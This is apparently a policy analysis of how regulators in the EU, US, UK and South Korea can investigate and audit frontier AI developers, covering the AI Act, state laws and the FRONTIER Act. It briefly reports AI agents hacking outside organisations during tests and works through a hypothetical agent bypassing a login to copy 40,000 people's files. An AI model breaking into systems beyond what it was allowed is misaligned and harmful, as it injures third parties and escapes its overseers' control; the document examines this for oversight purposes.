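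*Article 92*, in the European Commission's edition, lets the AI Office test a model after consulting a board of member states. The Office can do this if the company's answers are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk (a danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models). It can appoint independent experts and request access through an API (a connection that lets outside software query the model) or "further appropriate technical means", including source code. That phrase may also cover the model's weights, which the article doesn't mention, but a company could contest that.

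Under *Article 93*, also from the European Commission, officials can request that a provider comply with the rules, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Although these are called requests, a provider that ignores one can be fined. To request measures that reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern". Oddly, the line on recall doesn't require this, only that the measure be necessary and appropriate, as all measures must be. A company facing a recall without a prior evaluation would surely argue in court that the Commission had skipped a step.

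Article 94 gives providers procedural rights, chiefly a chance to respond before the Commission decides against them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A developer with annual sales of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. One with sales of €100 million could be fined up to €15 million, since 3% of its sales is less than that.

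### The first four months of EU enforcement

Model providers have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It gained these powers on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, each titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler says in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were less simple than their title suggests. Mätzler's firm represents model providers and had found the earlier supervision very cooperative. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help it learn what to ask for.

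OpenAI and Anthropic came under closer scrutiny after their agents hacked outside organisations during tests that summer. On 11 September, a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Office asked for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had since changed.

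On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies and said it had "only sent requests for information". Bloomberg's sources said formal investigations could open that month or in January (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So after four months the Commission had publicly used only the mildest of its three powers over models.

Some campaigners want the Commission to go further. Uuk summarises an open letter to the European Council, the body of EU national leaders, from The Future Society and other groups. The letter, whose supporters include the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urges the leaders to ensure full enforcement, in which the Commission starts with requests for information and can go on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. It points out that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare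 about themselves. Four months is a short time for a new enforcer, and starting with questions is sensible. But the Commission could have done more, because Article 92 allows it to test a model for systemic risk without first finding the company's answers inadequate.

A harder problem is whether the Act covers these incidents at all. Zhang Ying sets out the argument that it may not in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函* (2026), a Chinese legal analysis. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Act defines a "provider" as a company that places a model on the market. Together, these definitions suggest that a company may have no duties under the Act for a model still in testing, however dangerous the model is.

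Stanciuc's account of the Bloomberg report gives the opposing view, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument seems stronger if the escaped model was a version of one already on sale, since the company would then have duties regarding that model. The wording favours the company if it never meant to release the model. Until a court rules, developers have a reason to describe their riskiest activities as research.

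### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, relies mostly on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" business practices because it has no general AI law to enforce. If a developer says it deletes users' conversations but doesn't, that is deception. If the developer made no promises, the FTC must usually show unfairness, meaning substantial harm that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh.

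The FTC has strong powers to collect evidence. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer detailed questions about their business even when it doesn't suspect them of wrongdoing. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, about companion chatbots. When it does suspect a breach, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents, written answers or sworn testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce the demand. The company faces no immediate fine, and risks punishment for contempt only if it defies the court.

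The FTC has no general power to search a company's offices, and nothing in its statute expressly lets it order a company to open a model for testing. It usually cannot seek a civil penalty for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can collect more than $50,000 for each violation of an existing order or of some rules. In 2021, the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not recover money for consumers through section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which it had usually used to go directly to federal court.

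Settlements can still hurt a company. In 2021 the photo app Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' pictures. For a company whose value lies in its models, losing one could cost more than many fines. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance in its shops.

State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and most can demand documents or testimony before they sue. Many can also seek penalties for a first violation. Texas has gone further with an AI law that took effect in January 2026. After a complaint, its attorney general can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and monitoring. The company gets 60 days to fix a violation before the state can sue. Newer laws in states such as California impose specific duties on frontier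 developers and let attorneys general enforce them.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more specialised knowledge of frontier models than most of these enforcers but no power to compel anyone. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes standards and does not regulate companies. The center tests unreleased models because developers have agreed to let it. If a developer stopped cooperating, the center could test only what it could buy or download.

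### Britain and South Korea

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also relies on developers' consent for access to unreleased models and internal documents. One advantage of consent is that engineers may show a research partner an embarrassing result that they would pass to their lawyers if a regulator asked for it. But the company can end that access whenever it chooses.

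The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data regulator, has Britain's strongest relevant powers. It can demand information, inspect how a company handles personal data, enter premises with a judge's warrant and order changes. It can fine a company up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A 2025 law added powers to call people to interviews and to make a company commission a report from an approved expert. All these powers depend on personal data being involved, so the ICO would probably have no case if an AI agent shut down a factory without processing any.

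South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, gives the science ministry a right of entry. The ministry can demand documents and send officials into a company's offices to examine its records. It can do this when it suspects a breach of certain duties, including labelling AI-generated content and managing the risks of very large models, or when it receives a complaint about one. It can then order the company to stop or correct the problem. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country.

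The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised at least a year without fines while companies adjusted. A frontier developer could treat that as a minor expense, so the ministry's power to enter an office and learn what happened is more useful than its power to punish. Regulators can also apply pressure in other ways. In February 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app in South Korea after the country's privacy regulator recommended it.

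| | European Commission, over models | US Federal Trade Commission | UK data regulator | South Korean science ministry | US and UK AI institutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Compel documents** | Yes | Yes, through a court if the company refuses | Yes, about personal data | Yes, on a suspected breach or complaint | No |
| **Question staff** | Not expressly | Yes, under oath | Yes | Not expressly | By agreement |
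| **Enter premises** | No, though the AI Office can for some products | No general power | Yes | Yes | By agreement |
| **Test the model** | Yes | Not expressly | Can require an expert's report | Not expressly | By agreement |
| **Order changes** | Yes, up to recall | Yes, after a settlement or a legal case | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Fine** | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Mostly for breaking an earlier order or a rule | £17.5 million or 4% of turnover | 30 million won | No |

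### Warrants

In September 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector arrived at Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the firm, but its name had come up in the agency's selection process. Its president, Bill Barlow, asked to see a warrant and, since the inspector had none, refused to let him into the working areas. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the US Supreme Court sided with Barlow, although the safety law allowed inspections without a warrant.

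Under the ruling, inspectors can still get a warrant without evidence that a particular firm has broken the law. They can show a judge that they picked the firm under a general plan based on neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in an industry. An AI inspectorate could probably meet this test by visiting every developer above a set level of computing power on a regular schedule. It would have more trouble if it chose companies because an official disliked their executives' politics.

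Inspectors need no warrant when the company consents and in some emergencies. The courts also make an exception for closely regulated industries, whose owners can expect little privacy from the state. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about a yard that dismantled cars, the Supreme Court set three conditions for this exception. The government must have a substantial interest, inspections without warrants must be necessary to serve it, and the law must limit inspectors' discretion over when and what they search.

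AI developers probably don't fit this exception today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four industries in this class: alcohol, firearms, mining and automobile junkyards. It refused to add hotels, even though cities had regulated them for centuries. A detailed licensing law for frontier developers might change the answer, because in the mining case the Court gave weight to how thorough the regulation was. Lawmakers who want surprise inspections would be safer providing for quick warrants.

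Demands for documents have to meet a lower legal standard. An American agency generally has to show that the inquiry is within its authority, that the demand is reasonably specific and that the material is relevant. The company can object in court before it hands anything over. For AI, this favours inspection through written demands, which can obtain most of the evidence but give a dishonest company time to prepare.

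### Secrets and compelled speech

A company can rarely refuse an inspector on trade secret grounds. Trade secret protections mostly restrict what the authority can do with the material afterwards. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials may request only data that is strictly necessary, must protect it against hackers and must delete it once they no longer need it. The amended Act also lets the AI Office use information from its new product investigations only for the purposes of the Act, so it can't simply hand a file to tax officials.

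American law protects trade secrets partly as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a pesticide maker challenged the Environmental Protection Agency's use and disclosure of safety data the company had submitted. The Supreme Court held that if the government had promised confidentiality when the company submitted the data, breaking that promise could be a taking of property that required compensation. A government that tells AI developers in advance what it will publish should therefore find its law easier to defend than one that promises secrecy and later changes the terms.

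Free speech protections matter more when the government makes a company write something new than when it asks for an existing test result, which is a routine part of an investigation. Courts also tend to accept required disclosures of plain facts in advertising and on product labels. In 2024, however, a federal appeals court found that California probably violated the First Amendment by requiring online companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content, even though the companies would have sent those reports to the state in confidence. Requiring a company to give an opinion on whether a model might spread harmful ideas therefore looks much legally riskier than demanding the logs of a failed AI agent.

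In the United States, a company can't withhold documents just because they might incriminate it, but its employees can refuse to answer questions that might lead to their own prosecution. EU courts don't let the Commission force a company to admit that it broke competition law, and AI developers would probably claim the same protection under the AI Act.

### Companies abroad

Inspectors' powers of entry stop at the border. The Commission can write to a developer in San Francisco, but it can't send officials into the developer's headquarters without help from the United States. Its leverage comes from the European market. It can fine the company and restrict sales to 450 million people. That leverage works well against a company that earns a lot in Europe, but poorly against one that gives its model away and has no office there.

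Companies may also deny that the law applies to them. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply. The authority then ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The British regulator fined Clearview AI, an American face recognition company, £7.5 million in 2022. A tribunal cancelled the fine the next year for lack of jurisdiction, and a higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. The dispute over jurisdiction alone took more than three years, and a frontier developer might replace its models several times in that period.

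### One break-in, three investigations

Suppose a developer in San Francisco, testing an unreleased agent, asks it to collect statistics on disability benefits. The agent finds a government register, gets past the login page and copies 40,000 people's files. The developer may have left the test computer connected to the internet by mistake, the instructions may have been careless, or training may have taught the agent to finish its task even when it meets a barrier. To tell these explanations apart, investigators need the session's logs, the network settings at the time and the same version of the model to repeat the task with.

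Suppose first that the register belongs to Portugal. The Commission can request the logs and settings under Article 91, with a deadline and the threat of a fine. If the answers fall short, it can request access to the model under Article 92 and have independent experts rerun the task under different instructions. If only the version trained to finish at all costs breaks into the register, that training is probably the cause. But the developer's lawyers will reply that the Act does not cover the agent because it was a research model. Portugal's data protection authority can investigate the theft of personal data in the meantime, but it would have to establish jurisdiction over the developer and may lack the staff to run such tests.

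If the register belongs to the US government, the FBI can investigate under the federal computer crime law. With a judge's warrant, it could seize the logs within days, sooner than Brussels could get them by written request. But the law mostly punishes people who intentionally get into a computer without permission. If nobody at the company meant the AI agent to do so, prosecutors may close the case without explaining why it happened.

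The FTC could demand documents and testimony if the company had misled customers about its security, or if its carelessness counted as an unfair practice. That case is harder to make when the victims are benefit claimants who never used the product. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation could rerun the task only if the developer let it. None of these bodies has a job like the National Transportation Safety Board's, which is to find the cause of a plane crash whether or not anyone broke the law.

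In Britain, the ICO would lead on the stolen files. It can demand records from the benefits department, whose weak login page may be part of the problem, and from the developer if UK data law applies to it. If the developer had a London office, that would help show that the law applies and give inspectors premises to search under a warrant. The National Crime Agency could investigate a possible crime, but it too would have to find a person with a guilty state of mind. The AI Security Institute might be the best qualified to work out why the agent broke in, but it would need the developer to share the model voluntarily.

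In all three places, once a company knows about an investigation, destroying records to obstruct it can bring penalties. But if the developer deletes a log on its normal monthly schedule before anyone notices the break-in, the log is probably gone for good.

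## Which laws and agreements call for outside audits of AI developers?

A law can make a developer hire an outside auditor every year, whether or not anyone suspects a problem, unlike the investigations in the break-in example, which all begin after the agent has copied the files. In the United States, only Illinois has passed such a law for frontier developers, and its audit requirement starts in 2028. California and New York make developers publish safety plans but don't require an auditor to check them. A bill in Congress would replace these state rules with a national audit requirement. European law also uses outside checks, but mostly on products and models rather than on the companies that develop them.

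### Illinois SB 315

SB 315 passed the Illinois House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The audit duty applies to developers of such models that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, so it doesn't cover a young company with a very powerful model and few customers.

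Each large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

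The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. The Act mostly lets each company set its own policy on these topics, so one developer could treat a model as dangerous when it helps a novice with any step of making a pathogen, and another only when it helps with every step.

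The auditor's main job is to say whether the developer has "substantially complied". The Act calls for an audit of compliance with "this Section", which contains the rules on the framework, reports on new models, quarterly risk summaries sent to the state, and misleading statements. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so an auditor would check whether the company follows the incident procedure in its own framework, but wouldn't have to check whether its reports reached the state on time. Several law firms' accounts, including *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), instead describe an audit against the whole Act.

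Another provision suggests that lawmakers may have meant the audit to be broader. Illinois can accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires audits of incident reporting on terms at least as strict as the Act's. That condition makes little sense if the Illinois audit excludes incident reporting. A cautious developer could avoid the problem by paying for an audit of everything.

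The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring people with technical expertise in frontier model safety, and must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", although few of these exist for frontier AI so far.

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published. The company can require auditors to read the files on its premises and can forbid them to copy anything or take notes. The Act doesn't expressly let auditors interview staff or test a model. An auditor could argue that assessing a company's internal controls, as the Act requires, is impossible without talking to the people who run them. A reluctant developer could reply that "materials"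 means documents. Auditors often learn which documents matter from interviews, so the lack of an express right to interview staff may be the weakest part of the law.

In the report, the auditor must explain each material departure from the rules, recommend improvements, and assess whether the senior staff responsible have real authority. The auditor must also disclose conflicts of interest, methods, and the kinds of information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, but must describe the kind of material removed and explain why.

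State officials also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for more, the company must give them access to the report but can still make the same redactions. The attorney general might get the full version through other legal powers, and the Act does exempt any unredacted copy the state holds from public records requests. Still, the officials who enforce the law may often know no more about an audit than the public does.

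A bad audit brings no automatic penalty. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties in court, and would have to sue the company, for example for breaking its own framework or never hiring an auditor. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company covered, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue.

Developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027. The framework and audit duties start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Because the Act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, the first report may not be public until late 2028 or beyond.

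### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act follows in January 2027. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), both laws use the same computing and revenue thresholds as Illinois and require large developers to publish a framework. Neither requires an audit; a developer only has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess catastrophic risks and its protections against them. For instance, it could write that it hires biologists to test whether its models give help with pathogens, and leave every other risk to its own staff.

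*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, and government bodies verify what they say. The report argues that California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. That seems right, because the state can learn from a published framework what a company intends to do, but without an auditor it has few ways to learn whether the company does it.

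A developer that learns of a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. All three states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Illinois counts stolen model weights or a loss of control as incidents only if they lead to death or bodily injury. A developer will usually have nothing to report if its agent breaks into another organisation's computers, as Claude did during the cybersecurity tests described earlier, and nobody gets hurt. It would have to report the break-in if the harm reached catastrophic scale, or if the model had deceived the developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

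Penalties reach $1 million in California. In New York they are the same as in Illinois.

### Laws that create a profession of auditors

Illinois will require audits before it is clear who can carry them out. Latham & Watkins expects there to be few qualified auditors at first, because accountants may not understand AI safety and AI safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. California passed two laws in September 2026 to increase the number of auditors and set rules for them.

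SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how auditors can qualify as independent verification organisations, or IVOs. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider an auditor's technical skill, its methods for assessing risk and its independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO can accept payment from those companies at market rates. The agency must also write procedures for suspending IVOs that misrepresent their work or have cybersecurity lapses, and consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies.

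No company has to hire an IVO. One incentive is that if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence, though it doesn't settle the case. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier draft of the law would have had a commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". Lawmakers dropped both, so California will evaluate auditors before it has decided what makes an AI system safe.

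The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public registry of auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must register first. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not check their own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They can't assign someone to audit a company if that person held a responsible job in the same area there in the past 12 months. They must also tell the company about any gaps in the evidence or access they received, and keep their records for at least ten years.

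Earlier drafts would have made auditors wait 12 months after an audit before taking a job with the audited company. The final law only stops them from seeking or accepting such a job while the audit is under way. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's independence rules instead, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration, and the agency can refer them to the attorney general. But "state law" here most likely means California law, which does not yet require audits of frontier developers. An auditor who checks a San Francisco company for compliance with the Illinois Act may therefore not need to register in California. California's proposed Assure Act doesn't change this because it isn't law.

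Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 requires a legislative commission to study licensing IVOs and recommend a bill, which lawmakers could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition, an advocacy group, helped lawmakers work on several of these measures. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that 2027 would be "the year of the AI audit". That may be early for frontier developers, since Illinois's audit duty doesn't begin until January 2028. California's deadline for IVO criteria falls on the same day, so the first auditors in Illinois will probably start work before anyone has tested the new criteria.

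### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would create two kinds of outside check, depending on the developer's size.

The bill would require large developers to have an annual audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, in wording close to the Illinois Act's. A developer counts as large if it has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over the previous three years. The bill would therefore cover a company that sells $100 million of services a year and has spent $2 billion on training, which the Illinois Act would not. It also gives auditors access to a company's staff, systems and files, which would settle the argument over what "materials" means.

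Very large developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge both whether the framework is good enough and whether the company follows it. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the catastrophic risk that remains after the company's precautions. Nobody has a settled way to make that calculation, which would require an IVO to weigh, for example, faster drug discovery against a small and disputed chance of a man-made epidemic.

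The IVO would report at least every six months, to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften a draft before officials saw it. The company would have 14 days to tell the IVO how it would fix any problems, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the plan was adequate. Officials could read the unredacted report and order extra assessments, for example after an incident. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

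The Secretary could then suspend work on the model or restrict its use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the Secretary made a new finding, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Violating an order could cost $10 million per violation per day. Failing to hire an auditor or publish a report could cost up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. A company that went 100 days without a required audit could owe $100 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

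An IVO would have a strong reason to be careful, because it would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to lack acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But protection from lawsuits would give it less reason to be careful. A licensed IVO could be sued over a catastrophe only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and the victim would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms might take the work without this protection, since one mistake could bankrupt them, but the protection would also leave victims of a careless assessment with no compensation from the assessor.

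The bill would stop states from imposing rules on frontier developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, protect children, regulate how people and businesses use AI, and set terms for their own purchases. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. California's registry might survive because it imposes duties on auditors, although a developer could argue that it amounts to state regulation of audits.

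The FRONTIER Act turns one part of an earlier, broader draft, the Great American AI Act, into a separate bill. The earlier draft included a three-year ban on some state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

H.R. 9925 went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no later action. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that none of the AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. If Congress doesn't pass H.R. 9925 before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

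### The White House accord and the European rules

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, and it sets deadlines in December 2026 but states no penalty for missing them. A company that ignored a deadline would mainly risk bad publicity and the government's displeasure. If it falsely told customers that it had met the terms, it might also face action from the FTC, which can treat a false claim as deception.

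The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter covers models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, which is a tenth of the American threshold.

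Under that chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff. Signatories can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they searched properly and could not find a qualified evaluator. The company chooses the evaluator and sends its safety report to the AI Office, but it has to publish a summary only where that helps to reduce systemic risk. This is an evaluation rather than an audit, since the outsiders don't have to check whether managers kept their promises. The code sets no fines, but the Commission can fine a company that breaks the Act.

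Conformity assessment applies to high-risk AI systems, not to the general-purpose models underneath them. The law firm Cooley presents it as part of a wider move towards verifiable compliance. For most high-risk uses, however, the maker assesses its own product and issues what ISO calls a declaration, not a certificate. Approved outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices. The maker chooses and pays the outside body. Vietnam's AI law looks stricter. Cooley reports that it requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before deployment and again after significant changes.

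| | Who is covered | What outsiders check | Who picks and pays | What the public sees | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million a year | Compliance with the Act's framework section, including the company's own framework | The company | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
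| **California SB 53** | Same | Nothing required | – | The company's framework and model reports | $1 million | January 2026 |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Same | Nothing required | – | The company's framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| **FRONTIER Act, large developers** | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of $1 billion over three years | Compliance with the company's own framework | The company | Summary and redacted audit report | $1 million per violation per day | One year after enactment |
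| **FRONTIER Act, very large developers** | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of $10 billion over three years | Also whether the safeguards are adequate | The company, from licensed IVOs | Also a summary and redacted assessment | $1 million per violation per day | One year after an IVO with spare capacity gets a licence |
| **EU code of practice** | Signatories with systemic-risk models | What the model can do | The company | A summary, where needed | None in the code; up to €15 million or 3% of turnover under the Act | Fines since August 2026 |
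| **EU conformity assessment** | Makers of high-risk systems | The product against the Act's requirements, though often with no outsider | The company | No audit report required | €15 million or 3% of turnover | December 2027 or August 2028 |

### Could an audit certify a weak promise?

Suppose a developer's framework says that a manager will "consider" delaying the release of a model that can help design a pathogen. If the manager considers a delay for ten minutes and the company then releases such a model, an auditor in Illinois might have to report that the company complied. A company that promised to delay every such release but failed to delay one would get a worse report. It could also face a penalty, because breaking its own framework violates the law. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise companies to promise less.

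Defenders of the Illinois approach can reply that companies have to publish their frameworks, so researchers, customers and journalists can see which promises are weak. Lawmakers would also struggle to write technical thresholds in 2026 that still made sense in 2028. Auditors can find gaps between written policy and daily practice that outsiders could not otherwise see. These points have merit but don't answer the objection, because a clean report under SB 315 would mean that a company did roughly what it said it would do, and readers could easily take it to mean that its models are safe.

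The FRONTIER Act would handle this better, at least in principle. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, and IVOs would judge whether the biggest companies' safeguards are adequate. The Act's effect would depend heavily on how demanding the department made its requirements.

Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. An accountant can trace a payment because someone recorded it when it happened, but an AI auditor who arrives months after a release may find only a tidy explanation that staff wrote later. IVOs would partly solve this problem by monitoring the biggest companies continuously. The bill also requires those companies and their IVOs to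 keep the material behind each assessment for at least five years, though this is less than a running log of every important safety decision.

### Are the audits too expensive, or too early?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate audit costs $1 million or more. The smallest company covered in Illinois could pay for one with about 0.2% of its yearly revenue. Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says in a statement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that the bill covers "only the handful of companies" with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone.

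That group may grow. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections that about 30 models will pass the 10²⁶ threshold by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. The revenue limits would still exclude small firms, and the FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds. An Illinois developer that skipped its first audit would risk a fine of at most $1 million, about the price of a moderate audit. Companies that care about their reputation, which least need the threat of a fine, will probably pay for the audit anyway.

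The fee may not be the biggest drawback of an audit for a company. Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. For the public, that is partly the purpose of an audit. But a company that expects its auditor's notes to appear in court will have its lawyers watch every interview, and engineers may then say less.

Business groups also argue that audit rules have come before the standards they need. A witness for the California Chamber of Commerce told lawmakers that AB 1405 was "premature" because there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, and that a registry would spread poor audits and distrust, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. Testifying for the bill at the same hearing, the Transparency Coalition's chief executive said that businesses could not work without audited accounts and called the bill a good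 first step. The Chamber had a point about standards, which lawmakers partly accepted in the final law by requiring auditors to follow industry standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". But auditors learn what works by doing audits, so finished standards could take a very long time if audits have to wait for them.

### Do three state laws make a patchwork?

Levi and colleagues describe SB 315 as part of an emerging patchwork of state AI laws and note that Illinois passed it despite strong opposition from the Trump administration. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that supporters of the FRONTIER Act want uniform national standards because of this patchwork. If every state defined a dangerous model differently, a developer might have to run 50 sets of tests, and its safety staff would spend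 their time on paperwork.

So far the states have mostly copied one another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that California, New York and Illinois have in effect set a national standard, because the big developers operate in all three. A company can write one framework for all three states and use the 72-hour deadline everywhere. Latham & Watkins expects that, apart from the audit, Illinois will require only modest changes from developers that already comply with the California and New York laws.

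The objection is therefore weak for these three laws, but it will become stronger if states start to license auditors separately. An auditor might then need registration in California, a licence in Virginia and proof of competence in Illinois to examine the same company, and very few people are qualified to do the work.

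## Can an auditor chosen and paid by the company be trusted?

Under Illinois's law, the FRONTIER Act and the EU code of practice, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. Suppose an auditor charges a developer $1 million a year and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh first report puts $4 million of future fees at risk, while a lenient one is a risk only if somebody later exposes it. Other developers will read the report too, and some will prefer an auditor known to be lenient. Even an honest auditor feels this pressure, because many findings are matters of judgement and the milder wording is usually defensible.

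The need for a good reputation can make an auditor stricter, since a certificate from a firm that passes everyone is worth little to investors or insurers. Theory alone can't show whether this incentive is stronger than the incentive to please the client. The best evidence comes from factories in western India.

### A trial on pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the most polluting factories in the state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. Auditors had to renew their certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report. But according to auditors and factories cited in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report could cost as little as $200 to $300. That was less than the cost of taking the measurements,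 so some auditors presumably never took them.

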